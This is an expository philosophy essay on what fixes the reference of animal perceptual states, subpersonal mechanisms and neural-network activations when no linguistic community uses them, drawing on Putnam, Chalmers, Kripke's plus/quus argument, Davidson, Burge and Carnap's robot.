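# What fixes the reference of representations that no linguistic community uses

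## Intension, extension and what fixes each

A representation is an internal state or a public sign, such as the word "tiger" or a street map, that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Scientists also attribute representations to things that speak no language, such as an animal that has noticed a predator, a mechanism in the visual system or a trained neural network. Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing, kind or property it picks out. A theory of reference has to explain why a representation picks out one thing and not another, and for words the usual explanation begins with the people who use them. English speakers apply "tiger" to some animals, withhold it from others and correct each other's mistakes. No community uses a state inside an animal's brain or a pattern of numbers inside a network in this way. Philosophers disagree about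 whether such states refer to anything definite and, if they do, what determines their reference.

### Basic terms

The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational item that carries its content, and the content is what the representation is about. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. On a map, the vehicle is a set of lines on paper. *What the hell is a representation anyway* lists candidates for vehicles in the brain, including the firing rate of particular neurons, the pattern of activity across a population of neurons, and the way that activity unfolds over time. The same essay extends the distinction to image classifiers, whose contents might include dog heads, curves or fur and whose vehicles are aspects of the network. A neuroscientist can measure a firing rate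 precisely without knowing what, if anything, it represents.

The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) warns that this notion is considerably idealised, since some plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly not trees. Extension also leaves out part of what people ordinarily call meaning. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then have the same extension but plainly differ in meaning. Putnam follows tradition and calls the missing element the intension, which he describes as the concept that goes with the term. Later writers mostly define an intension more exactly, as a function from possible circumstances to extensions. As Chalmers explains in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*,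 the heart and kidney terms have different intensions because in some possible worlds some creatures have hearts but no kidneys, so the terms have different extensions there.

Describing the intensions and extensions of a set of signs is a different task from explaining why the signs have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) calls theories of the first kind semantic and theories of the second kind metasemantic, so the question of what fixes reference is metasemantic. The entry illustrates the distinction with an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist can record which acts a distant community counts as polite or rude, but even a complete record would not explain what about the community's members puts that code of manners in force rather than another. The entry adds that the same distinction applies to mental representations. Semantic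 work can proceed without a metasemantic theory. For example, *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) gives a formal semantics for the vectors and parameters of artificial systems without presupposing any theory of what grounds their content.

The two-step account is an answer to that question for words. Let @ be the actual circumstance, and let usage be whatever speakers do that helps fix a term's content: applying the term, correcting one another, and deferring to people who know more.

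1. Usage fixes a function *I*, the term's intension, which assigns to each possible circumstance *c* a set *I(c)*.
2. The term's extension is *I*(@), the value of that function at the actual circumstance.

Speakers' practice determines what an animal must be like to count as a "creature with a heart", and biological facts determine which animals meet that condition, even if nobody has a list of them.

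An extension can therefore change in two ways. First, *I* can stay the same but take a different argument, as when a species loses its heart in the course of evolution. Second, a different function can replace *I*. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, a true sentence about Anand and chess would have been false, whatever Anand did at the board, if speakers had used "chess" only for what is in fact tennis. Speakers' habits are also facts about the world, so the world has two roles that are easy to confuse. It determines the function and is also the function's argument.

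### Twin Earth and the elm

Putnam argues against a pair of traditional assumptions. One is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that presupposes nothing outside the person. The other is that a term's intension determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same psychological state cannot use a word with different extensions.

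To show that they can, Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet very much like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H₂O. It is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. We can suppose that Oscar₁, who lived on Earth then, and Oscar₂, who lived on Twin Earth, were duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. On Putnam's view, Oscar₁'s word "water" still applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as the word would on each planet two centuries later.

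The reasoning depends on how people explain such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that this is the same liquid as most of what speakers in the community have been calling "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the explanation no longer applies. Discovering whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research. An English speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have made an honest mistake.

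A critic could reply that in 1750 "water" meant whatever passed the tests of 1750, but Putnam argues against the same view of "gold". He imagines a piece of metal that passed every test available to Archimedes but would, for example, have separated into two metals when melted. If Archimedes had watched this happen, Putnam argues, he would have concluded that the piece might not be gold, so whether his word applied already depended on a hidden nature that he could not describe. Putnam concedes that nobody can be certain how ancient Greek words worked and relies more on present-day English. The argument is persuasive for speakers, but its evidence is their readiness to take back an earlier judgement when they learn more. It is not obvious that a perceptual state or an activation pattern has any counterpart to that readiness.

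Putnam's other main example comes from ordinary life. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", the word applied to elms, because other people can tell the trees apart and he was prepared to rely on them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few need to know how to test the metal, and through those few the whole community has a way of recognising gold. Words of this kind are like steamships, which need a crew, rather than hammers, which one person can use. Putnam regards the causal chains that carry a proper name from one speaker to the next as a special case of the same cooperation.

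The two examples show different influences on reference. No one was an expert on water in 1750, so the two Oscars' words differ in reference because of the liquid in their surroundings. Elms and beeches grow on the same planet, and a speaker who confuses them still refers to different trees with "elm" and "beech" because other speakers can tell them apart. Putnam therefore complains that traditional theory leaves out "the contribution of society and the contribution of the real world". Society can contribute without experts. Putnam allows that "chair" involves no division of linguistic labour, and that "water" involved none before chemistry. But even in 1750 the community supplied the samples, since the word was tied to what speakers generally called "water" and not to one person's glass.

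### The case as a table

The two-step account can explain the basic Twin Earth case. The Oscars share their usage and so share *I*, which returns different extensions because their surroundings differ. The account has trouble with a further claim that Putnam and Saul Kripke both make, that given that water is in fact H₂O, nothing in any possible world counts as water unless it is H₂O. If the lakes had been full of XYZ, they would not have been full of water. An intension that respects this claim picks out H₂O in every circumstance, and Oscar₂'s word does not have that intension.

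Two-dimensional semantics keeps both ideas by evaluating a term at a pair of circumstances, one considered as actual and the other as counterfactual. Considering a circumstance as actual means supposing that things really are that way and asking what the term would then refer to. Considering it as counterfactual means holding the actual facts fixed and asking what the term picks out in a situation that could have happened but did not. In the table, "watery stuff" means the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes, and each cell shows what "water" picks out.

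| Considered as actual | Counterfactual circumstance: watery stuff is H₂O | Counterfactual circumstance: watery stuff is XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| **Watery stuff is H₂O** | H₂O | H₂O |
| **Watery stuff is XYZ** | XYZ | XYZ |

The top right cell, which tends to surprise people, covers someone on Earth describing a merely possible world with XYZ in its lakes. That person's word "water" would apply only to H₂O in that world, if there were any, and not to the XYZ in the lakes.

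The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the primary intension of "water": H₂O if the actual watery stuff is H₂O, XYZ if it is XYZ. Each row gives a secondary intension. Oscar₁'s is the top row, which has H₂O throughout, and Oscar₂'s is the bottom row. Chalmers (1995), in *The Components of Content (1995 version)*, puts this formally. Let *F(v, w)* be what a concept refers to in world *w* if *v* turns out to be actual, and let *a* be the world that really is actual. Then

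- the primary intension is *f₁(v) = F(v, v)*;
- the secondary intension is *f₂(w) = F(a, w)*.

At the actual world both intensions give *F(a, a)*, so they assign the concept the same referent there. Strictly, *v* is a "centred" world, one with a marked individual and time. The marking matters in Putnam's story because both planets are in one galaxy, and a description of that galaxy does not settle what "water" refers to unless it also specifies which planet the thinker is on.

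Several philosophers developed structures of this form for different purposes, and *The Foundations of Two-Dimensional Semantics* (Chalmers 2004) compares their vocabularies. Frank Jackson's "A-intension" and "C-intension" correspond closely to the primary and secondary intensions. David Kaplan's "character" and "content" apply to words such as "I", whose referent depends on who says it.

### Which intension usage can fix

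The slogan that usage fixes intension can refer to primary or secondary intension, and the table counts against the secondary reading. The Oscars use "water" in the same way, so if usage fixed the secondary intension, both would have the same row. Instead, one has the top row and the other the bottom, because the liquid in their lakes differs. The secondary intension of "water" therefore depends on a fact about the world that usage does not supply. The primary intension does not depend on that fact, because it covers both possibilities and leaves open which of them obtains.

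Describing usage more broadly doesn't save the other reading. If usage includes what a word is applied to, then Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ use their words differently, since Oscar₁ applies his to H₂O and Oscar₂ applies his to XYZ. But the two practices differ only in the liquid, so this description just counts the world's contribution as part of usage and leaves the explanation unchanged.

The argument does not cover purely descriptive phrases such as "the watery stuff". The rows for this phrase are identical, with H₂O in the first column and XYZ in the second, whichever circumstance is actual. Its secondary intension is therefore the same as its primary one, and usage could fix both. Usage also has to fix more than a diagonal, because "water" and "the watery stuff" have the same diagonal in a table of this size, yet only "water" is rigid, meaning that it keeps its actual referent in counterfactual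 circumstances. Chalmers accordingly treats the pattern that leads from a primary to a secondary intension as part of the concept, even before any discovery about chemistry.

Putnam holds that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, much as "jade" applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If the samples had shared no hidden structure, their superficial features would have determined what counted as water. What counts as the same liquid also depends on which properties are important, and Putnam describes importance as relative to interests. In one context only chemically pure water qualifies, and in another the contents of Lake Michigan do. Usage thus has to supply a stock of samples, a standard of sameness, a way to handle samples that turn out to be mixed, and a decision about whether the term is rigid. Anything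 that replaces usage will have to supply these things or make them unnecessary.

Chalmers and Jackson give society different roles in the two steps, so its place is less clear than Putnam's phrase suggests. On Chalmers's treatment of "elm", a deferential speaker's concept picks out, roughly, whatever trees the people around the speaker call "elms". The function belongs to the individual, and those people's habits are part of the circumstance to which it applies, like the chemistry of the lakes. Jackson gives the community a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes his view that shared conventions require every competent speaker to associate the same reference-fixing criterion with a word. This explains how people coordinate, for example how someone asked for salt knows not to pass the sugar. Removing the community would remove what fixes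 the function if Jackson is right, but an isolated thinker could still have primary intensions if Chalmers is right, because only one kind of fact on which the function's output can depend would be missing.

Robert Stalnaker rejects the assumption, shared by Jackson and Chalmers, that the diagonal is a kind of meaning. On his "metasemantic" interpretation, each row of a table represents a meaning that an expression could have had in different circumstances. As Chalmers points out, those circumstances can include worlds where people use the word in an entirely different way, for instance with "Hesperus" as a name for Mark Twain. Actual usage cannot fix a diagonal that runs through such worlds, because usage varies from row to row. The diagonal instead represents how meaning depends on usage and surroundings together. The claim that usage fixes primary intensions is therefore plausible only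 on the interpretations of Jackson and of Chalmers, who ties primary intensions to a thinker's idealised reasoning. The negative result, that usage does not fix the row, is more secure because it needs only two speakers with matching habits and different rows. Stalnaker is an externalist (someone who holds that content depends partly on facts outside the individual), so he has no reason to deny that such a pair is possible.

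### Taking society's share away

If no linguistic community uses a representation, the world can still help fix its reference, since there is H₂O in the pond whether or not anyone has a word for it. But there are no speakers to select samples and set a standard for what counts as the same kind of thing.

Perhaps evolution, training or the rest of the system fixes *I* instead of usage. The two-step account would then survive with a different first step. For artificial systems, *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* lists the candidates currently under discussion: functional role, informational relations, downstream use, conditions for misrepresentation and structural correspondence.

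Perhaps the world alone fixes both intension and extension. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about embeddings (the lists of numbers by which AI models encode texts and images), comes close to this view when it holds that representations are about certain items in the world because those items took part in creating them. The paper adds that they must do so "in the right way", and the account depends heavily on this qualification. A pond takes part in producing an animal's perception of water, but so do the light, the animal's retina and the individual molecules. The pond is also a sample of many kinds, including liquid, H₂O, drinkable stuff and water with mud in it. If an intension is a function from environments to extensions, the environment can provide the function's argument. But it is hard to see how it could also choose the function unless some of these kinds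 are privileged independently of anyone's interests, which a defender of this answer would have to argue.

The remaining possibility is that there is no determinate reference to explain. Frances Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* is a current example. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan as a realist about vehicles who treats content pragmatically and denies that any substantive representation relation holds in the cases that cognitive science describes. On such a view, a firing pattern is as real as anything else in the brain, but the statement that it represents an edge is justified by its usefulness to the people who make it. On a weaker version, a state might definitely concern water and not predators, with no fact about whether it concerns H₂O or drinkable liquid in general.

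What fixes reference may differ among representations that no community uses, because they lack a community in different ways. A whole animal acts on its perceptual states and bears the consequences when they are wrong, though no other animal's usage settles what they are about. A mechanism inside a brain is less like a speaker than a whole animal is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* calls the states of such mechanisms "subpersonal". They may occur in the head of a fluent speaker who never applies or corrects them and does not know that they exist. Only other mechanisms use them. The entry's notes suggest that theories of content devised for ordinary beliefs and desires may also apply, in broad outline, to states like these. An activation, the numerical state of a network's units while it processes an input, is a third case. No community exchanges or corrects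 activations, but many networks learn from text that people wrote, so human usage helps to shape their internal states indirectly.

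## Whether usage has to be the usage of a community

Speakers apply a term, correct mistakes and defer to others. They also intend the term to refer to something and follow a convention about what it is for. Ordinary speakers do all of these things, but it could be possible to do some without the others. If a creature without a community could do enough of them, its states might get an intension in roughly the way that words do.

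A solitary animal can do some of what makes up usage. A fox that stalks voles and ignores stones is sorting the things around it. If it pounces on a clump of moss, sniffs it and walks away, it has given up its first response, but it has corrected itself only if that response was wrong by some standard and not merely followed by a different one. It is harder to grant that the animal intends to refer. Intentions already have content, so using them to explain the content of its other representations would leave their own content unexplained. Deference requires somebody to defer to and convention requires a population, so a solitary creature can come close to these only by relying on its own past, as a castaway does by following notes made a year earlier.

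That leaves application and perhaps self-correction. The best-known argument that these are not enough comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke presents an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work as it struck him, and stays neutral on whether it succeeds.

### Plus and quus

In outline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A word or state has content only if something settles which uses of it are correct, including uses that nobody has made yet.
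2. Nothing about one individual, considered in isolation, settles this. The individual's past uses fit many different rules. So do the individual's dispositions, which are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.
3. In a community, other people's agreement provides a basis for calling a use correct or incorrect.
4. So an individual can count as meaning something only in relation to a community.

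Most philosophers accept the first premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the extensionality condition. In the two-step account's terms, something has to select one function *I* over all rivals that give the same results for every case so far.

The second premise rests on an example, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, restates briefly. Suppose that a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Now define a function called quus:

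- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer that fits this past meaning is 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. The sceptic assumes that the person's memory and arithmetic are perfect, and lets the person cite anything about their past behaviour or mental life.

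A general instruction, such as "count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result", doesn't settle what the person meant, because "count" needs an interpretation too. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can reply that the person always meant "quount", a rule that agrees with counting in every past case but differs from it later. The sceptic can make the same reply to any further instruction.

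Dispositions look more promising because they cover questions that have not come up. Yesterday the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. But nobody has dispositions for every sum, since some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime. Kripke defines another function, skaddition, which matches addition for every pair of numbers that the person could handle and gives 5 for the rest. The person's dispositions fit both functions. People are also disposed to make errors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, Smith is computing some other function perfectly rather than adding badly. Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what a person will say, whereas meaning concerns what the person ought to say. This objection is less persuasive, because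 many philosophers deny that meaning prescribes what anyone ought to say.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic and words to mental symbols. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives the example of a thinker's mental symbol for horses. On a dark enough night, the thinker would apply the symbol to a cow that looked like a horse. If the symbol means whatever the thinker is disposed to apply it to, it means *horse or cow*, and the thinker has made no mistake. In a later paper, Boghossian adds that the sceptic's case relies on features of content, not on facts about what has the content. The same challenge would therefore apply to an animal's perceptual state or a network's activation.

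The solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person makes it true that the person means plus. Instead, it describes when people may say that someone means plus. A customer and a grocer may say it of each other when their answers agree often enough. Someone alone since birth can check their answers only against their own confidence, so whatever seems right to them is right. On a bolder view, correct use consists in agreement with what the community is disposed to do. This provides a standard of correctness, which Kripke's version only lets people act as if they had. Boghossian finds the fullest defence of the bolder view in an earlier book by Crispin Wright.

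### Whether a community does any better

Blackburn (1984) points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* that communities are finite too, so no community is disposed to add numbers that are too big for all of its members. Its dispositions therefore fit skaddition as well as addition. The members might even follow different deviant rules and have agreed so far by luck. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. A sceptic who can ask whether today's use is faithful to yesterday's meaning can also ask whether one person's use is faithful to a neighbour's.

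Communities also make mistakes. Boghossian observes that many errors are systematic, because the conditions that fool one person fool everyone with similar eyes. If one thinker would take the cow for a horse, so would 17,000 similar thinkers. A community can correct Smith's arithmetic because most people remember to carry, but it cannot correct an error that all its members are prone to make. The bolder view therefore has to accept that "horse" means *horse or cow*.

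Blackburn uses an orchestra without scores to illustrate what the bolder view would need. A player who hits C sharp while the others play a C major chord is wrong simply because the note clashes. Judgements are different, since a person who went on saying that 57 + 68 = 125 would still be right if everyone else suddenly began to say 5. Wright (1984), looking back on the earlier book, agrees that the community fares no better than a solitary speaker with respect to objective meaning, and holds that only a "thinner" notion of correct usage can be rescued.

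Kripke's more cautious version avoids these objections, since in it he does not claim to have found the missing fact. Boghossian objects instead to its condition for saying that Jones means addition, which is that Jones's answers agree with those of the person judging. A judge who knew that he himself was drunk would want Jones to agree with the answers the judge gives when he adds reliably, not with his current ones. The condition could then just as well leave out the judge and require only that Jones has usually answered with the sum.

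Someone who thinks usage must be communal can reply that an isolated individual still has no way to be wrong. The chapter *Normativity and Community* argues more generally that socially isolated individuals cannot generate norms or standards of correctness. Blackburn uses an example from Michael Dummett against claims of this kind. A castaway, alone since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it on demand, perhaps only with the help of rough diagrams. It is natural to say that the castaway follows principles and sometimes breaks them.

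Kripke allows us to say that a castaway follows rules, but holds that we then take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. On Kripke's view, we cannot say that the castaway follows a rule when we consider him in isolation. Blackburn answers that we also apply our own criteria when we judge that there is a tree on the island, yet the tree does not depend on us. This reply seems right, but it does not explain what the castaway's rule-following consists in.

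Blackburn suggests looking at a wider range of dispositions. A person is disposed to give answers, to withdraw them after checking, and to repeat the same procedures on larger numbers. A glass is fragile even with respect to rocks near Alpha Centauri that it will never reach, and a person's disposition to add may extend to unreachable numbers in the same way. In 1989 Boghossian thought that the burden of proof lay with Kripke, but according to the Stanford entry he had rejected the comparison by 2015. An ordinary glass could be near Alpha Centauri, but a person who handled arbitrarily large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

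So there is no agreed answer to the problem of finitude, whether we consider an individual or a community. Some philosophers try to rule out quus by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and others try to explain error through biological function. Neither idea obviously requires more than one creature. Others treat facts about meaning as irreducible, and some of them still hold that nobody can follow a rule without training in a shared custom. There is therefore still a case that a community is necessary, but the sceptic's argument alone doesn't establish it.

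A standard of correctness can come from outside a system without coming from a community. Blackburn imagines two physically identical calculators. Designers meant the first to add, but a hardware flaw makes it compute a deviant function. They built the second to compute that deviant function. An output that is a mistake in the first is correct in the second, so the standard must come from the designer's purpose rather than from the machine itself, and one designer would be enough to supply it.

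If correctness were agreement within a linguistic community, the fox's perceptual states and a network's activations would have no content. On Kripke's version, people could still say that the fox sees a vole, but the attribution would rest on their criteria. This is close to Egan's view that content depends on its usefulness to those who attribute it. If the sceptic's argument works against communities as well as individuals, the content of words is as doubtful as that of activations, and the lack of a community does not explain why activations are hard to interpret.

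### Davidson's second creature

A weaker social requirement may be easier to defend. The Stanford entry distinguishes communitarian views, which require a speaker to mean what the members of some community mean, from interpersonalist views, which require a speaker to have used words to communicate with someone. Donald Davidson held an interpersonalist view. His triangulation argument, developed in essays from the 1980s onwards, begins with a different problem from Kripke's.

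When a creature responds to a table, the response has many causes along one chain. A lamp shines, light bounces off the table, a pattern forms on the creature's retina, and a signal travels along its optic nerve. The same chain precedes the response on other occasions, so the response is as regularly connected with the retinal pattern as with the table. Davidson argues that nothing about this creature alone determines whether it is responding to the table or to the retinal pattern. If a second creature responds to the table in a similar way, and each notices the other's response, there are two causal chains. They run through separate retinas and nerves but meet at the table, and this shared cause is what both creatures are responding to. If only one of them responds, it can also make sense to say that one of them is mistaken.

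Davidson does not think this triangle is sufficient for thought, since two animals hunting together might form one. He thinks the creatures must also communicate in language. In Verheggen's reconstruction, which the Stanford entry summarises, a thinker has to be aware that they could be mistaken, and this awareness can come only from linguistic interaction with another person about a world they share. Verheggen regards this as a necessary condition for thought, not an explanation of thought in simpler terms.

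Davidson's triangulation does less to fix reference than it seems to. The two creatures' causal chains meet at the table, but they also run further back to the lamp and to the carpenter who made the table, so Davidson has to specify the nearest shared cause. A second creature does little to settle which feature of the table matters, because the table, its front surface and a brown piece of furniture are all at the point where the chains meet. A single animal can receive several different patterns from the table on its own, by looking with two eyes or walking round it.

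Tyler Burge replies, most fully in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that many animals' perception already singles out distant objects. The evidence is perceptual constancy, the capacity to register a property as the same while sensory stimulation varies. When an animal moves from two metres to four metres away from a rock, the rock's image on its retina shrinks to about half its former width. If the animal's visual system still registers the rock as the same size, its state corresponds to the size of the rock, not the size of the image. To explain how the system does this, a scientist has to treat the varying images as effects of one size at different distances. Such constancies occur in animals without language, including, on Burge's account, some insects.

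A follower of Davidson can say that constancy gives scientists a reason to describe an animal's states in terms of distant objects but gives the animal no idea that it could be wrong. Burge answers that an animal can be wrong without having a concept of error. His position is more plausible for perceptual states, since even a street map can misplace a bridge, and a map has no concepts. Davidson's requirement is more plausible for belief, if having a belief means being able to reconsider it in light of reasons.

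However, constancy does not solve Kripke's problem. A mechanism that tracks a rock's size also tracks any property that has coincided with size so far but will diverge from it next year. Constancy helps locate the referent in the world, but something else has to determine which kind it belongs to.

If Davidson is right, the fox has no thoughts, however well it hunts. Two networks trained on the same photographs would not meet his condition either, because they might respond to a cat in the same way without responding to each other. If Burge is right about animals, it would be better to look in a network for a state that stays the same while the pixels vary with distance and lighting. Burge's argument does not itself establish that such a state would represent anything, since it concerns perception in whole animals.

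### Arthritis and deference

Burge also made the strongest case that content depends partly on a community's usage. In his example, from a 1979 paper, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, since arthritis affects the joints. Burge then imagines that the patient's body, behaviour and experiences are the same, but that doctors, lexicographers and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the thigh. In that situation the patient's sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh" would be true, and he would have no beliefs about arthritis, even though only other people's use of the word is different.

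Burge's *Other Bodies* draws a parallel lesson from Twin Earth for differences in physical surroundings. He holds that in both cases the content of the person's thought changes, not just the object to which a constant content applies. Chalmers's approach to "elm" suggests a way to resist this conclusion about content. The two patients might share a primary intension, roughly *the ailment that people around here call "arthritis"*, which picks out different ailments in different communities. Even then, other people's usage helps determine what the patient is thinking about.

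Burge's arthritis case provides little evidence about creatures without a language, because Burge changes the use of a word that the patient has already acquired. If vets began to use "arthritis" more broadly, what a limping fox perceives or expects would not change. The case therefore shows that a community can help fix the contents of its speakers' thoughts, but not that all content depends on a community.

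Many philosophers explain the patient's case by saying that he defers to experts, or at least to other speakers. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, argue that externalism never needed deference. They distinguish expert deference, the view that non-experts share the meaning of some words only by deferring to experts, from communal deference, the view that a speaker has to intend to use a word with the reference it already has. They don't find expert deference in Putnam or Burge, and they read Putnam's remarks about relying on people who can recognise gold as a point about knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether a ring is gold should ask a person who can tell, but it doesn't follow that the word "gold" gets its meaning from deferring to that person.

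Their counterexamples to expert deference are effective. Some people distrust doctors and defer to religious gurus, yet they still use "arthritis" for arthritis. Nobody is an expert on tallness, but people talk about it without difficulty. It is also hard to say who the experts are. A specialist who speaks only Mandarin may know everything about arthritis and have no bearing on what an English word refers to. If experts must also use the English word correctly, then their use cannot be what makes a use correct.

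The case against communal deference relies more on stipulation. In Cappelen and Deutsch's example, an anarchist called Alfred has trained himself never to intend to use a name as other people use it. He hears from a neighbour about a noisy baby called Alpha and later complains about Alpha's screaming. They say that he still refers to Alpha. A critic might answer that deference consists in behaviour, not in what Alfred tells himself. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Alfred also avoids any behaviour the critic proposes. But if that behaviour includes ordinary things like using "Alpha" to ask the neighbour about the baby, it is unclear whether someone who avoided all of it would still be using the name.

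Cappelen and Deutsch keep the causal connections between speakers. On their view, Alfred refers to Alpha because he picked up her name from someone who was already using it for her. Alfred differs from the fox because he has taken over a word, although neither of them defers. If they are right, animals and networks do not fail to refer merely because they cannot form an intention to defer. But their account explains how an existing reference passes from one user to the next, not how a state that came from no earlier user gets a reference. They also doubt that anyone can explain the causal connections without using notions such as reference and meaning.

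### Simple thoughts

Even if a creature needs no community, its states may have less definite content than the sentences people use to describe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out further arguments from Davidson to this effect. Suppose Fido the dog barks up a tree after a cat. We say Fido believes that the cat is in the tree, but we could equally say he believes that the small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard. Davidson sees nothing in the dog's behaviour that would settle which description captures how Fido thinks. Davidson also holds that a belief about cats requires many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and persist through changes, and that only speech could justify attributing so many. His main argument is that having a belief requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language.

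In reply to the argument about Fido, David Armstrong said that everyday reports of an animal's belief identify the situation the belief is about without describing how the animal conceives of it. Other philosophers think experiments on what animals can discriminate would narrow down the possible descriptions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to the demand for a large stock of beliefs. No two people have all the same beliefs about cats, so a strict version of the demand would imply that no two people can have beliefs about the same thing.

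Hans-Johann Glock takes a position between philosophers who deny that creatures without language have any thoughts and those who hold that animal thoughts differ from human ones only in degree, because animals perceive different things. He rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but he thinks the other arguments reveal real limits on thought without language. On his view, animals can have simple thoughts, but reports of these thoughts fit awkwardly because words such as "believes" have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the animal's life.

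If those who deny animal thought are right, "the fox believes that there is a vole in the grass" is at best a convenient way to predict what the fox will do. If the difference is only one of degree, better evidence could in principle make the report as accurate as a report of a person's belief. On Glock's view, the report could be true and still suggest distinctions the fox does not make, such as between voles and other small rodents. Glock discusses the thoughts of whole animals, but similar caution makes sense for the labels researchers give to parts of a network. A state they label "dog head" might be about something in the pictures without distinguishing dogs' heads from wolves' heads.

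## Intensions for a thinker or machine without a public language

An intension that does not come from a community might come from how an individual responds, or would respond, to different cases. Rudolf Carnap proposed this for words in 1955 and applied it to a robot as well as a person. David Chalmers defines a thought's intension by what the thinker could conclude from full information about the world, and Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja appeal to a speaker's readiness to take back earlier judgements. These proposals all begin with a subject who has words or at least thoughts, so it is less clear how much of them applies to a state of a creature or machine that has neither.

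### Carnap's questions to Karl

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagines a linguist who knows no German and studies the speech of one man, Karl. The linguist shows Karl various things and notes which ones he calls "Hund", which ones he refuses to call "Hund", and which ones he won't commit himself about. The word is vaguer the more things there are in the last group.

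This survey can only give a word's extension, however long it goes on. Suppose one linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, Karl will never meet an animal that shows which linguist is right. According to Carnap, the philosopher W. V. Quine holds that neither linguist is right or wrong, and that choosing between the translations is a matter of convenience.

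Carnap's solution is to ask Karl about animals that don't exist. The linguist can describe something like a horse with a horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one. If Karl would call it "Pferd", his answer supports "horse or unicorn", and if he wouldn't, it supports "horse". The linguist can even ask about things that the laws of nature rule out. Karl doesn't have to believe in any of them, since people easily answer questions about dreams and fairy tales.

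Carnap therefore defines the intension of a predicate *Q* for a speaker *X* as the general condition that an object must meet for *X* to be willing to apply *Q* to it. To allow for vagueness, he uses two properties:

- *X* is disposed to affirm *Q* of an object if and only if it has *F₁*;
- *X* is disposed to deny *Q* of an object if and only if it has *F₂*.

Objects with neither property fall into a zone of vagueness. For "Mensch" ("human being") this zone is almost empty among animals now alive, but it is large among possible animals, because Karl has never had to decide about a creature halfway between a man and a hawk. The word's intension for Karl therefore leaves some possible cases undetermined, and Carnap infers that Karl does not completely understand his own word.

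The definition does not mention a community. If Karl's neighbours began to call cows "Pferde", the intension of Karl's word would not change unless Karl became willing to use it differently.

### The robot and its blueprint

We can find out whether something has a disposition by testing it or by studying how it is built. For example, we can learn whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate from ten miles an hour by driving it, or by studying the engine and calculating. Carnap thought the physiology of his time was not advanced enough to make the second method practicable for Karl's nervous system, so he turned to a robot whose construction the investigator knows in detail.

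Carnap's robot has three inputs. Input A observes objects, input B takes in descriptions of kinds of object, written in the robot's own language, and input C receives a predicate. The investigator enters a predicate in C and either shows an object to A or enters a description in B. The robot then affirms, denies or abstains on whether the predicate applies to that object, or to anything that fits that description. The investigator begins by showing objects to A, then uses the predicates interpreted this way to write descriptions for B.

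An investigator with the blueprint can calculate the robot's answers to these questions instead of asking them. The design and the laws of physics may imply that the robot, given "Q", will answer yes exactly when the object in front of it has *F₁*, and no exactly when it has *F₂*. The calculation may thus give the general condition for each answer, whereas observation gives one answer at a time. The investigator can also calculate what the robot would do if it saw an object that nobody can produce, such as a unicorn.

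The calculation fails for input A if the laws of physics rule out the object. Suppose the investigator asks how the robot would respond to liquid iron at 60°F. The calculation requires the law that iron is solid at that temperature, because otherwise the robot's own cogwheels might melt. Assuming that the robot is looking at liquid iron at 60°F contradicts this law, and any response follows from a contradiction. But a card describing liquid iron at 60°F is an ordinary card, so the investigator can calculate the robot's response to it.

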